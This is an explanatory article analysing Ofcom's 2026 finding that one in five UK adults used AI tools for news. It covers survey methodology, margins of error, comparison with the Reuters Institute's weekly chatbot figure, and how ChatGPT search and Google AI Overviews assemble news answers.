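# Ofcom's 2026 finding that one in five Britons use AI for news

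## Who did Ofcom ask, and what was the question?

Ofcom, the UK's regulator for broadcasting, telecoms, post and online safety, reported on 15 September 2026 that 21% of UK adults had used an AI tool for news in the past month. An AI tool is an app or service, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that writes answers to a user's questions. The figure comes from the News Consumption Survey, Ofcom's yearly survey of where people in the UK get news. Ofcom had not asked respondents about using AI for news before, according to *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026), an article in the journalism trade title Press Gazette.

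Ofcom runs surveys like this because the law requires it to study audiences. *Media Nations UK 2026* (2026), Ofcom's yearly review of television and radio, cites the Communications Act 2003, which requires the regulator to carry out and publish consumer research (sections 14 and 15) and to produce an annual factual and statistical report on the TV and radio sector (section 358). Ofcom also counts monitoring news use on television, radio, print and online among its regulatory duties, and it has run the adult survey every year since 2013. In 2017 a new Royal Charter made Ofcom the BBC's external regulator, which gave it another reason to measure how many people the BBC's news reaches.

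### What came out, and when

Ofcom published the results in stages. The adult survey's technical report, online questionnaire and data tables are dated 14 May 2026 on the web page for Ofcom's *News in a changing media landscape* (2026). On 29 July Ofcom included some first findings on news, and the wording of the main question, in Media Nations. The full account, Ofcom's *News Report 2026* (2026), followed on 15 September with supporting slides and separate chart packs for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

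The AI figure in the News Report comes from Ofcom's News Consumption Survey. Some other figures in the report come from different people, because Ofcom also drew on its tracker of attitudes to public service broadcasting, a survey about local media, and a survey it ran straight after the May 2026 elections in Scotland, Wales and parts of England.

Ofcom summarised the AI finding for the press and the public in the headline *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026). "Keep up with" suggests a habit, but the survey's main question requires much less than that.

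### The people

Critical Research, a fieldwork company, surveyed 5,397 adults aged 16 and over. According to Ofcom's *Annex Methodologies* (2026), 3,718 answered online and 1,679 face to face, with an interviewer entering the replies on a computer. This 69:31 split is close to the 70:30 mix that Ofcom gives in the News Report. The mix used to be 60:40.

The face-to-face interviews are meant to reach people who seldom or never go online, whom an online panel would miss. This matters more for a question about AI than for one about television, because people who fill in online surveys are probably more likely than the average adult to have tried ChatGPT. A larger online share of the sample will therefore tend to raise any figure for AI use unless the weighting corrects for this.

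Weighting means counting some answers for more than others, so that the sample matches the population. Ofcom needs it because it interviewed 3,597 people in England and exactly 600 in each of the other three nations, which gives it enough respondents to report results for each nation separately. Northern Ireland has roughly 3% of the UK's people but supplied 11% of the interviews. Ofcom describes the sample as nationally representative, but it leaves this survey's quotas and weights out of the annex and keeps such details for its technical reports. Ofcom's earlier *Adults News Consumption Survey combined F2F and online technical report* gives an idea of the usual practice. For the 2022 edition, Ofcom matched its online respondents to official statistics on recent internet users by region, working status, ethnicity and other characteristics. For the AI figure, the most important missing detail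 is whether the 2026 weights also adjust for how much time people spend online.

Chance error is probably a smaller source of doubt than how people understood the question, which the margin of error does not measure. For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error on a proportion *p* among *n* people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* at 0.21 and *n* at 5,397, that is about 1.1 percentage points either way. The margin is wider for subgroups. Ofcom interviewed 583 people aged 16 to 24, so a result near 50% in that group has a margin of about four points. Both margins are somewhat too narrow for the real survey, because weighting adds error and online panel members are volunteers rather than a random sample.

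In the News Report, Ofcom describes the survey as continuous across the year, to capture the ups and downs of news use. According to the annex, interviews for the 2026 results ran from the start of November 2025 to the end of March 2026, with a target for each month. Under the old design, Ofcom interviewed in two bursts. For the 2022 edition, these ran from November to early December and from March to early April. The new fieldwork fills the gap between the bursts, so one big story is less likely to skew the whole result, but it covers much the same season and still leaves out the summer. The answers were between five and ten months old when Ofcom published the headline, which is a long time for products as new as AI tools.

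Ofcom runs an online-only survey for 12 to 15-year-olds and reports the results separately, so the one-in-five figure doesn't include anyone under 16.

### The question

Ofcom prints the question wording in Media Nations, under its charts of the platforms people use. Respondents look at a list of outlets or services of one type and pick any they have "seen or heard news on in the last month". Questions D1 to D22 follow the same template, each for a different type of media.

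Ofcom then reminds respondents that they may include news they actively watch or listen to and "news that you just happen to see or hear". It tells them that it means news of all types, including politics, sport, entertainment, celebrities, local events and events around the world.

A percentage built on this question measures reach, the share of people who used a source at least once in a stated period, regardless of how often or for how long. Someone who heard one radio bulletin in a taxi in the past month counts the same as someone who listens every morning. The news question as printed sets no minimum time, whereas Ofcom's weekly reach figures for television channels normally count only people who watched for at least 15 minutes in a row. Barb, the industry body that measures TV audiences, requires three minutes.

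The reminder also covers incidental exposure, which means coming across news without looking for it, such as seeing a headline on Facebook or a newspaper left open on a train. There is good reason to count it, because a great deal of news now reaches people this way and a survey limited to deliberate use would miss it.

The drawback is that the totals include some very slight contact with news sources. Media Nations reports that 33% of UK adults in the News Consumption Survey had seen news in a printed newspaper in the past month. It also quotes IPA TouchPoints, a separate survey of how people in Great Britain spend their time, in which only 21% read a printed newspaper at least monthly. The two surveys use different methods and cover different areas (TouchPoints leaves out Northern Ireland), and Ofcom cautions that TouchPoints figures may not match those from other sources. Still, a gap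 of 12 points for something as familiar as a newspaper suggests that many people who "saw news" in one would not call themselves newspaper readers.

### What counts as AI

The AI item may well follow the same template, but neither the news section of Media Nations nor the overview of the News Report gives its wording or lists the AI services that Ofcom offered to respondents. The questionnaire of 14 May should show both. Ponsford writes that Ofcom asked people whether they "had used AI to access news", and he reports a separate figure for ChatGPT, which implies that respondents could select at least one service by name. Ofcom says that 21% "report using AI tools for news".

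People can see news on a tool without using it for news. Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT for a recipe that suits a heatwave, and the answer mentions that a hosepipe ban began that morning. Under the template, she has seen news on an AI tool, but she might reasonably say no if asked whether she had used AI to access news. The summaries don't show how much of the 21% depends on cases like hers.

A second uncertainty concerns search engines. Many AI tools are chatbots, which here means tools that people converse with outside a search engine. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) makes the same distinction when it examines "standalone AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google Gemini". An AI search summary is an AI-written answer shown above, or in place of, the ordinary search results. Google's AI Overviews are the best-known example, and ICTbusiness' *UK Users Are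 Turning to AI Search* shows that Ofcom had looked at them in an earlier study of internet use, *Online Nation 2025*.

The summaries of the 2026 survey do not make clear whether someone who googles a football club and reads the AI-written paragraph at the top of the page counts as getting news from AI or from a search engine. If this counts as AI, the 21% includes people who have never opened a chatbot or chosen to consult an AI. If it counts as search, the 21% leaves out a way of encountering AI-written news that takes no effort or decision. A clear instruction in the questionnaire would only partly solve this problem, because people tend to remember the brand they went to, and most would say they had used Google.

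Ofcom's own categories also vary between reports. Media Nations gives search engines and AI a joint trust score, whereas the overview of the News Report ranks news from AI services separately.

Something similar has happened with the term "online intermediary", which means a service that passes on news made by others. The glossary of the News Report lists search engines, news aggregators (apps such as Apple News that collect stories from many publishers), social media and video-sharing platforms, but not AI tools. On the next page, Ofcom reports that 73% of adults get news through online intermediaries, and it includes AI tools in that figure. The figure therefore covers a type of service that the definition leaves out. The difference may be small, since it depends only on people who used an AI tool for news and no other intermediary, and Ofcom doesn't say how many people did that.

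The slip is understandable, because AI tools don't fit the earlier definition of an intermediary well. In a questionnaire for earlier research on media plurality (whether the public can draw on enough independent sources of news), Ofcom defined intermediaries as services that stand between the publisher of an article and its reader and influence which news the reader sees, and it recognised three types. A search engine or social network gives the reader the publisher's article or a link to it, while an AI tool gives the reader its own text, which may be based on several articles or on none that the reader can see. The 2026 glossary describes intermediaries as distributing publishers' content and not "producing and distributing their own news content", but a chatbot arguably does some of both.

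### Why 2026 cannot be set beside earlier years

Ofcom introduced the wider question when it redesigned the survey in 2025, and the results published in September 2026 are the first from the new version. Ofcom's *News consumption in the UK* (2023) gives the older wording: "Which of the following platforms do you use for news nowadays?" Ofcom changed "use for news" to "seen or heard news on", which includes news that people come across by accident. It also replaced "nowadays", which respondents could interpret as they liked, with the last month, hoping people would think about what they had actually done. The reminder about sport, celebrities and passing encounters now tells respondents to take "news" in its broadest sense.

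Some in the industry had wanted changes of this sort. *Dear Ofcom*, an opinion piece in the trade title The Media Leader, objected to an earlier result that only 34% of people over 16 read news brands in print or online "nowadays", and blamed the method. In 2026 the figure for newspapers in print and online was 44%, but actual readership had not grown by a tenth of the adult population.

In July 2025 Ofcom reported, from its old survey, that 68% of adults got news from TV, including on-demand services, and 70% got it online. In 2026 the figures were 79% and 82%. The online rise could plausibly be real, but the television rise could not, because television's audience was shrinking. Barb found that the share of people who watched broadcasters' programmes in an average week fell from 73% in 2024 to 70% in 2025. The new questionnaire is the most likely explanation for most of the rise for television,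 and perhaps for online as well.

Ofcom expected this, and says that reported news use is higher on every platform as a result. In the News Report, it asks for caution in direct comparisons with previous years but calls the overall patterns "informative when compared with 2025". In its July annex, it had said that direct comparisons are not possible. The annex is the safer guide, but Ofcom does not always follow it. The News Report's overview says that the gap between Facebook and YouTube as places to find news has halved since 2025, which compares figures from before and after the redesign.

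If Ponsford is right that Ofcom had not asked about AI before, there is no earlier figure to compare with the 21%, which comes from a broad question asked over one winter. Ofcom can report a rise or a fall only after it asks the same question again.

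## What did the survey find about AI and news?

The survey found that 21% of Britons use AI for news. Ponsford reports that ChatGPT was the most popular AI app for news, used for that purpose by 13% of all adults in the past month, and that use of AI for news was highest among people aged 25 to 34, at 37%. Ofcom adds that it was also above average in the AB social grade, which covers households in higher and intermediate managerial, administrative and professional jobs.

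Of the 21% of adults who got news from AI tools, about six in ten used ChatGPT, perhaps alongside other tools. The rest, 8% of all adults, used other AI tools but not ChatGPT.

### Which groups use it most

In the survey, 21% of UK adults reported getting news from AI, including 37% of those aged 25 to 34. That age group makes up roughly 17% of UK adults, so the rate among all other adults works out at about 18%, around half as high. Around seven in ten of the people who get news from AI are under 25 or over 34.

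Part of the age pattern reflects who uses AI at all. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship and online side hustles*, a summary of separate research on adults' media habits, reports that 54% of UK adults use AI tools for any purpose, including 74% of those aged 25 to 34 and 79% of those aged 16 to 24. If the two sets of figures are comparable, about four in ten adult AI users get news from AI (21 ÷ 54), as do half of those aged 25 to 34 (37 ÷ 74), though these ratios are rough because they combine different surveys. Adults aged 16 to 24 are the most likely to use AI, but fewer than 37% of them get news from it, which is less than half of the AI users in that age group.

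People aged 25 to 34 also get news from more sources overall, averaging 18 a month against about 12 for all adults, according to Telecompaper's *One fifth of UK adults use AI tools to access news*. That is about 50% more, while their use of AI for news is about 75% higher than average. Using more sources, or being more willing to tick boxes on a long list, could therefore explain some of the 37% but probably not all of it.

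Differences between the UK's nations are harder to judge, because Ofcom's comparison of them in *Media Nations* covers television, audio, online news, social media, newspapers and magazines, but not AI. Ofcom's *Media Nations Scotland 2026* (2026) ranks the 20 individual services most used for news in Scotland, and no AI tool is among them. The lowest entry is BBC Radio 1 at 17%, so at most 17% of people there used ChatGPT for news, which is consistent with its 13% across the UK. With only 600 interviews in each of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, a result of 21% in any one of them would have a margin of error of more than three points. Two of these nations would have to differ by about five points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

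Among children aged 12 to 15, Ofcom found that 78% got news through social media, 39% watched television news and 16% went directly to a news organisation's website or app. The overview of the News Report again gives no figure for AI.

### How exact are the percentages?

The margin of error of about 1.1 points on the 21% falls to 0.9 on ChatGPT's 13%. The result for 25 to 34-year-olds rests on 981 interviews, so its margin is wider, even for a simple random sample:

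1.96 × √(0.37 × 0.63 ÷ 981) ≈ 0.030, or 3 percentage points.

Even the low end of that range, 34%, is far above the 18% or so for everyone else.

Weighting widens all of these margins. England has about 84% of the UK's population but supplied only 67% of the interviews, because Ofcom interviewed extra people in the other three nations. To restore the balance, Ofcom counts each English answer nearly five times as heavily as each Northern Irish one. One person's answer counted five times provides less information than answers from five people, because the weight also magnifies anything unusual about that person.

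Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² ÷ Σ*w*², where *w* is each respondent's weight. When all the weights are equal, this is the number of interviews. Correcting for the four nations alone reduces Ofcom's 5,397 interviews to an effective sample of about 4,700, and the margin on the 21% rises from 1.1 points to 1.2. Weights for age, sex or working status would reduce the effective sample further. Even if they cut it to half the number of interviews, which would be a heavy loss, the margin would be about 1.5 points on the 21% and a little over 4 on the 37%, and "one in five" would still be a fair description.

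About 57 million people in the UK are 16 or over, so the 21% who use AI for news are about 12 million adults. ChatGPT's 13% is a little over 7 million, and a margin of 1.1 points is about 600,000 people.

### AI beside other routes to news

Most of the figures below come from the charts in Media Nations. They show the share of adults who saw or heard news by each route at least once in a month.

| Route to news | All adults | Ages 25 to 34 |
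|---|---|---|
| Any online | 82% | 92% |
| Television, including on-demand | 79% | 75% |
| Radio and other audio | 66% | 71% |
| Social media and video-sharing platforms | 60% | 77% |
| Newspapers and magazines, print or online | 45% | 44% |
| AI tools | 21% | 37% |

Broadcast television, excluding on-demand viewing, reached 76%. Online, 73% of adults got news through an intermediary and 57% went directly to publishers' sites and apps. AI tools have already overtaken news aggregators, a much older type of service, which reached 17%. The four-point gap is too large to be explained by sampling error.

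Ofcom found that 37% of people aged 25 to 34 had seen news in a printed newspaper or magazine in the past month, the same share that Ponsford reports for AI tools. But the survey counts so much slight contact with print that the match may not mean AI has become as normal a route to news as print for people of that age.

At least 48% of adults must have used both intermediaries and publishers' own sites for news, because the figures for the two routes add up to 130% and only 82% of adults got any news online.

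Ofcom found that only 5% of adults got their news entirely from intermediaries, including 2% who got it only from social media. At most about 3% of adults could therefore have relied on AI alone. The true share is probably well below that, because the 3% also includes people who used only a combination such as Google and Facebook. Since 21% of adults got news from AI and only 5% used intermediaries alone, at least 16% of adults, or about three-quarters of those who got news from AI, also got some from television, radio, print or a publisher's own site.

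Ofcom takes the 5% as a sign that intermediaries generally complement other ways of getting news rather than replace them, which goes a bit further than the evidence allows. Someone who used to read a newspaper's website every morning and now asks ChatGPT for the headlines isn't among the 5% if he hears one radio bulletin in a month, even though AI has replaced most of his news reading. The low figure does show that few people get news only through intermediaries. To find out whether AI is displacing other sources, Ofcom would need to track how much people use each one over time.

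### The BBC's reach

The BBC remains the most widely used news provider. Ofcom found that its services together reach 77% of adults, compared with 50% for ITV and around a third each for Sky and Global. BBC One alone reaches 59% of adults. The BBC's overall reach ranges from 66% among people aged 16 to 24 to 87% among those aged 75 and over.

The new questionnaire probably lifted these figures along with the rest, so they can't show whether the BBC's audience has grown.

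The BBC's 77% and AI's 21% are not directly comparable. The BBC produces news, while AI tools mostly restate what others have reported, so a person can use both at the same time. Ofcom partly accounts for this overlap on social media. When it includes people who saw BBC News on social and video-sharing platforms, the BBC's reach rises from 77% to 80%, and from 66% to 73% among 16 to 24-year-olds. Ofcom makes no such adjustment for AI tools, so the BBC's total would omit someone whose only contact with BBC News that month was a ChatGPT answer drawn from a BBC report. Many such readers could not have reported this contact anyway, because they would not have known where the answer came from.

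### How much time AI takes up

Ofcom also estimates that the average adult spends 72 minutes a day on news. Ponsford reports that 26 of those minutes go through online intermediaries and eight are on publishers' websites. 久遠 (2026), in *英国成人の21%がAIでニュース接触 Ofcom調査、ChatGPT利用は13%*, an article on the Japanese trade site Media Innovation, gives totals of 34 minutes online and 18 on television. That leaves 20 minutes for radio, print and other sources.

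AI tools are somewhere within the 26 minutes, along with Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Google and the news aggregators. It would be tempting to give AI a share in proportion to its reach, but reach and time are different quantities. They are connected like this:

average minutes per adult = reach × average minutes per user.

Publishers' websites reach 57% of adults and take up eight minutes a day when averaged across all adults, or about 14 minutes a day for each person who uses them. Only the reach is available for AI tools, so the minutes per user can't be calculated.

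Ofcom's question would produce the same 21% figure whether people used AI for news once in the month or every day. If everyone in the 21% read one AI answer about the news in the whole month and spent a minute on it, AI would account for less than half a second of news a day, averaged over all adults. If they each spent ten minutes a day getting news from ChatGPT, 300 times as much, the average would be about two minutes a day, or 3% of all the time adults spend on news.

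Even in the heavier scenario, AI would account for a small part of the 72 minutes. For AI to account for as much news time as publishers' websites, its users would have to spend an average of 38 minutes a day getting news from it. That seems very unlikely, although it is consistent with the survey's results.

### Are one in five people "keeping up" with news through AI?

Ofcom says on its website that a fifth of adults use AI "to keep up to date with the latest news", which implies regular, deliberate use. But the survey's standard question counts anyone who came across news once in a month, even by accident, and that news can be about a celebrity or a football transfer.

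Other publications used different verbs. Telecompaper says people use AI "to follow the latest news", which has the same problem as Ofcom's wording. Ponsford's headline says only that people use AI "to access news", which is safer. The Japanese headline may be the most faithful, because its word for what people do with news, 接触, means contact or exposure.

A result from Scotland suggests how little news use it takes to be counted in the survey. Ofcom found that 21% of adults there had seen or heard news on Spotify in the past month, the same percentage as for all AI tools across the UK. Podcasts presumably explain most of the Spotify figure, and some of those listeners surely follow a daily news programme, but few people would take it to mean that one in five Scots keep up with the news on Spotify.

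Ofcom's separate survey about the elections of 7 May 2026 comes closest to testing whether people use AI to keep up with the news. Ofcom asked people who knew about the elections where they had seen news and information about them in the preceding weeks. Media Nations lists the top 20 answers. Political leaflets came first at 61%, followed by the BBC's main television news programmes at 35%. Social media had 15% and search engines 6%. AI tools don't appear on the list, which goes down to 5%.

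The election results don't show that people avoid AI when the news is important, because a question about one event will always produce lower figures than a question about all news. Social media fell just as steeply, from 60% for news in general to 15% for the elections. The same proportional fall would have put AI tools at about 5%, on the edge of the list. The results do suggest that the share of people who learned something about the elections from an AI tool was closer to one in twenty than to one in five.

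## How do people get news from an AI tool?

Getting news from a chatbot takes some effort, because a person has to open ChatGPT or Gemini and type a question. Amy Ross Arguedas calls this "quite intentional" in *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026), a podcast interview from the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. She is a co-author of the Institute's Digital News Report, a yearly online survey of news use that covered 48 markets in 2026. Google's AI Overviews take no extra effort, because they appear on the results page whether or not the person searching wanted an answer from AI.

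### From question to answer

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT "What did the Bank of England decide today?" a few hours after the Bank has announced its interest rate. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that writes using patterns it has learned from an enormous amount of text. That text stops at a cut-off date, usually months before the model is released to the public, so ChatGPT has to look up today's announcement.

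ChatGPT searches the web for only some questions. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, it may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also select a search themselves. The word "today" in a question makes a search very likely, but ChatGPT might answer "Why are interest rates so high?" with or without one.

If ChatGPT does search, it typically rewrites the question as one or more targeted queries and sends them to outside search companies. OpenAI gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", look at the results, and then search for "CHS-114 conference 2025" to follow up on one drug. For a question about the Bank of England, the first query might be "Bank of England interest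 rate decision" with the date, and the second might be about how the Bank's committee voted.

ChatGPT can also use the person's rough location, which it estimates from their internet address, and details saved from earlier chats. People in different places should therefore get different answers when they ask for "the local news", and even the same question about a national story may bring up different sources for different people. These details make little difference to a question about interest rates.

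The queries go to a search index, a stored catalogue of web pages that automated programs called crawlers have collected. A news site can appear in ChatGPT's results only if it allows OpenAI's crawler to access its pages. OpenAI ranks the results by "multiple factors", which it doesn't list.

Some news also reaches ChatGPT directly from publishers. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature, it said in *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) that answers would draw on material supplied by partners as well as on outside search providers. It had worked with publishers including the Associated Press, Reuters, the Financial Times and News Corp, which owns The Times and The Sun. OpenAI did not say how often an answer would use a partner's material instead of the open web.

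The language model then receives passages from the pages along with the original question, and uses them to write its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Here the passages might come from the Bank's statement and two or three news reports, and the answer would be a paragraph giving the new rate, the vote and the reasons. In principle, the facts in the answer come from the passages, but the model can misread a passage or fill a gap with something it learned in training.

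Finally, ChatGPT attaches links, so readers can select a citation to open the page behind it or open a list of sources. OpenAI warns that results and citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect", and advises people to check whether the page supports the answer and when the publisher last updated it. The date matters for a story like this one because a report on the Bank's previous decision would look almost the same.

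### The same question without a search

If ChatGPT answers without searching, it can use only what the model learned before its training cut-off. It might reply that it has no information about today's decision, or it might describe the last decision in its training data, which would sound like news but could be a year old.

The model would probably do much better on the background. It could explain who sets the rate, and why a higher rate tends to slow inflation, without looking anything up. Much of any news report is background like this, so an answer from training data can be mostly right and still miss the one fact the person asked for.

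It is hard to say how often AI tools search the web to answer questions about news. Ahmed's *How Does ChatGPT Search Work?* cites an analysis of 80 million ChatGPT queries by Semrush, a marketing software company, in which about 46% led to a web search. But that analysis covered queries in general, and Ahmed describes a version of ChatGPT search built on GPT-4o, a model several generations old. The share for news questions today could be far higher.

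Ahmed also calls the boundary between the two kinds of answer "invisible" to users. That is a little too strong, because links are a good sign that ChatGPT has searched. A lack of links is weaker evidence that it hasn't, since OpenAI says only that searched answers "may" include citations.

### When the answer comes with the search results

Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024. By mid-2025 these summaries had more than two billion monthly users, according to Alphabet's chief executive Sundar Pichai, as cited in Geo News' *Google expands visibility of news links in AI-powered search results* (2026). People in the UK can't switch the summaries off. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes them as a core part of Search. The only alternative it lists is a "Web" filter, which people can select after each search to see plain links.

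Google's method is otherwise close to ChatGPT's. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) explains that a custom version of Google's Gemini model works alongside its ordinary ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways* (2026) mentions another technique, which Google calls "query fan-out" and which runs several related searches at once to find more relevant pages.

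Google's systems assess whether a summary would add anything to the usual results and is likely to be good enough to show. The company doesn't publish the criteria, so Xu and colleagues tested them by running 55,393 trending searches through the US version of Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026, each in a browser with no history. A summary appeared for 13.7% of the searches.

AI summaries appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of other searches. They appeared for 58.1% of searches with six or more words, but only 3.4% of two-word searches. Someone who types "What did the Bank of England decide today?" is therefore much more likely to get an AI summary than someone who types "interest rates", even if both want to know the same thing.

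The rate also varied by subject. It was 7.5% for politics and 9.6% for law and government, compared with 26.2% for business and finance and 39.9% for science. Xu and colleagues think the low figures for politics reflect editorial choices that Google has not disclosed. That is plausible, although Google says in general terms that it limits summaries on sensitive and fast-changing topics.

The overall 13.7% is the share of searches in the study that produced a summary, not the share of all Google searches. Just over half of the study's searches were about sport, where summaries were uncommon, and most were only a few words long. *Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries* (Tobitt, 2026) quotes a Semrush figure of 47% across all kinds of search. The study is the better guide to what happens when many people suddenly search for the same thing, as they do with news, but it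 covered only the US.

The summaries in the study cited a median of eight pages. Nearly 30% of the sites they cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search, which query fan-out could partly explain. The five most cited sites were YouTube, Wikipedia, Facebook, Instagram and USA Today, and only the last is a news publisher. But these five made up only 20% of citations, and the rest came from thousands of other sites.

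A person can also move from a summary into a conversation. On a phone, typing a follow-up question under an AI Overview opens AI Mode, a feature Google added in March 2025 that gives longer answers with more links. Someone who only meant to search is then using something very like a chatbot. The Reuters Institute's figures don't include this use because they cover only standalone chatbots.

### Does Google still hold back on breaking news?

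For a while, Google did not show AI Overviews for the biggest news stories. In May 2025 Jaffer Zaidi, its vice-president of news partnerships, told a publishers' conference that they "are purposefully not triggered for hard news queries", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *AI Overviews Showing For Breaking News More Often And Above Top Stories* (2026).

The Reuters Institute found much the same in the UK in the first half of 2026. When it searched for the latest news about the Iran war, Google showed Top Stories, a row of recent articles from publishers, and no AI summary. Searches for background on the war did produce a summary. Define, a company quoted by MediaPost, also got Top Stories and no summary when it searched for "iran war". Define suggested that language models might be too slow for breaking news, and that Google was probably guarding against mistakes.

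NewzDash, which sells search-tracking software to publishers, found that AI Overviews still appeared on 5.38% of searches for breaking news and major headlines in March 2026, compared with 60.51% for health. Search Engine Roundtable reported these figures in *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026). In March, the site also published examples of summaries appearing above Top Stories for breaking news about the baseball player Gerrit Cole and the carmaker Rivian.

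Google has since relaxed the limit. In May it announced in *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* that some questions about developing topics would get a little AI-written context followed by a prominent row of articles. The change began to reach users in June. Shehata (2026), who runs NewzDash, reports in *Top Stories in AI Overviews* that by July, 17.46% of the UK results that included Top Stories had them inside an AI Overview. The reported rates were 15.91% for breaking news and major headlines, 31.52% for entertainment and zero for health.

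The March figure of 5.38% is a share of searches, while the July figure of 15.91% is a share of results that already had Top Stories, so the two don't show that summaries of breaking news tripled. The July figure could also be too low, because it leaves out any summary that appeared above a separate Top Stories box.

Some of the new summaries contain very little AI writing. When Tobitt searched for "Burnham social care" on 30 July, she got an introductory sentence from Google followed by articles from the BBC, The Guardian and Caring Times. A reader would learn more from the headlines than from the AI. Still, Tobitt sees the change as a sign that Google is increasingly willing to summarise breaking news, and the UK figures support her. The restriction the Reuters Institute described no longer applies in general.

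On 15 October, Google announced that it would offer the rows of articles in more regions and languages, show more links within its AI answers, and place those links higher up (Gangwar, 2026, *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites*).

AI-written news is also starting to reach people who have not searched for anything, so people may not always use AI for news deliberately. Shehata reports that Google is introducing AI summaries in Discover, its feed of articles tailored to each user's interests. Gangwar mentions that AI Mode can now track information for people, which could work much like a news alert. Neither gives figures for how many people get news in these ways.

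### What people use chatbots for

The Reuters Institute asked people who use chatbots for news what they do with them. The table shows the five most common answers across 45 markets.

| Use | Share of people who use chatbots for news |
|---|---|
| Asking follow-up questions | 42% |
| Getting the latest news | 35% |
| Summarising news | 34% |
| Judging how reliable a source is | 33% |
| Making news easier to understand | 30% |

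These percentages are shares of the people who use a chatbot for news. About 10% of people across the survey's markets do so in a given week, so the 42% who ask follow-up questions are roughly 4% of the public. The answers add up to 174%, so the average user chose at least 1.7 of them.

Follow-up questions were the most common use in 33 of the 45 markets. This suggests that many people ask a chatbot about a story they have already seen elsewhere, which would fit the Institute's finding that the heaviest users already follow the news closely. But a "follow-up" could also be a second question about something the chatbot has just told them.

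Summaries ranked first in the UK, as in Canada. The UK ranking is less certain than the figures for all 45 markets, because only 4% of UK respondents said they use chatbots for news each week. In a sample of 2,000, that would be 80 people, and a result of 34% among 80 people has a margin of error of about ten points, so summaries could easily have come first by chance.

Some of the differences in other countries seem to fit local conditions. Getting the latest news came first in Taiwan and South Korea, where many people are used to news aggregators. Checking the reliability of sources ranked high in Hong Kong and Turkey, which score low on press freedom, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low.

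More than a third of users said they got the latest news from chatbots, but Mitali Mukherjee, the Institute's director, says in the podcast that breaking news "is not surfaced in AI chatbots at this point". Her claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of how ChatGPT searches for current information, and better fits Google's earlier limits on AI Overviews.

Some of the other uses don't require a search. A person can paste an article into ChatGPT and ask for a shorter or simpler version, which the model will produce from the pasted text. If someone asks whether a newspaper is reliable, a chatbot can answer from training data, from pages it finds, or from both, but it will mostly repeat what others have written about the newspaper rather than check its stories.

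The Institute also asked why people use chatbots for news. The most common reason was wanting more depth or explanation (42%), followed by speed (39%) and help summarising complicated stories (36%). People also cited being able to get an answer to any question (35%), putting together stories from different outlets (35%) and translating news into their preferred language (33%).

Only 24% said a chatbot is the first place they go for most things, and 23% said they prefer dealing with one. Most people seem to choose a chatbot for something specific it does, such as explaining a story or saving time. Habit may matter more as people use chatbots in other parts of their lives.

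## Why did another survey find 4 per cent, and is use growing?

The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) found that only 4% of people in the UK use AI chatbots for news in a given week. This was the lowest figure in any of its 48 markets, which averaged 10%. Among UK adults, 4% is a little over two million people a week, while Ofcom's 21% is about 12 million a month.

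Both results could be right, because the surveys asked different questions. The most obvious difference is that Ofcom asked about use over a month and the Reuters Institute about use over a week, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### How the two surveys differ

The polling company YouGov ran the Digital News Report survey online. According to the Reuters Institute's *Methodology*, YouGov set quotas for age, gender and region in every market and for education in most. In 13 markets, including much of Western Europe, it also set quotas for how people had voted. About 2,000 people took part in each market, or 97,520 in total.

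The Reuters Institute asks which news brands people have "used to access news" in the last week, according to its *United Kingdom* (2026) page. Its chatbot question presumably has similar wording, since the Institute describes the result as weekly use for news. In its template, Ofcom asks where people have "seen or heard" news.

| | Ofcom | Digital News Report | Likely effect on Ofcom's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
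| Period | Past month | Past week | Higher |
| What counts | Seeing or hearing news | Using a chatbot for news | Higher |
| Meaning of "news" | Reminder to include sport, celebrities and chance encounters | No such reminder in the printed questions | Higher |
| Type of AI | AI tools, perhaps including search summaries | Standalone chatbots only | Higher |
| Ages | 16 and over | 18 and over | Slightly higher |
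| Method | 69% online, 31% face to face | Online only | Lower |
| Fieldwork | November 2025 to March 2026 | Mid-January to end of February 2026 | Very little |
| UK sample | 5,397 | About 2,000 | None, but Ofcom's is more precise |

Including 16- and 17-year-olds makes little difference to Ofcom's figure. The UK has about 1.6 million of them, under 3% of the people Ofcom counts as adults. Even if they all got news from AI, the figure for people aged 18 and over would still be about 19%.

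The difference in method makes the gap harder to explain. The Reuters Institute advises readers to treat its results as representative of the online population, because online samples tend to overstate online news use. The effect should be small in the UK, where 95% of people are online, but the institute's 4% is more likely to be slightly too high than too low for the whole country. Ofcom's face-to-face interviews probably made its figure lower than an online-only survey's would have been.

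### Can a longer period turn 4% into 21%?

More people do something at least once in a month than in a week. The size of the difference depends on whether the same people do it every week.

If a steady 4% of adults use a chatbot for news each week, monthly reach could be anywhere from 4% to about 17%. It would be 4% if the same people used one every week, and about 17% (4% × the 4.35 weeks in an average month) if nobody used one in more than one week of the month.

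The truth must be somewhere in between. A simple way to estimate it is to divide each week's users into people who return every week and people who use a chatbot for news only once in the month. If *r* is the share who return every week, then:

monthly reach = weekly reach × (*r* + 4.35 × (1 − *r*)).

| Share of each week's users who return every week | Monthly reach if weekly reach is 4% | Weekly reach needed for 21% a month |
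|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 5% |
| A quarter | 14% | 6% |
| Half | 11% | 8% |
| Three-quarters | 7% | 11% |
| All | 4% | 21% |

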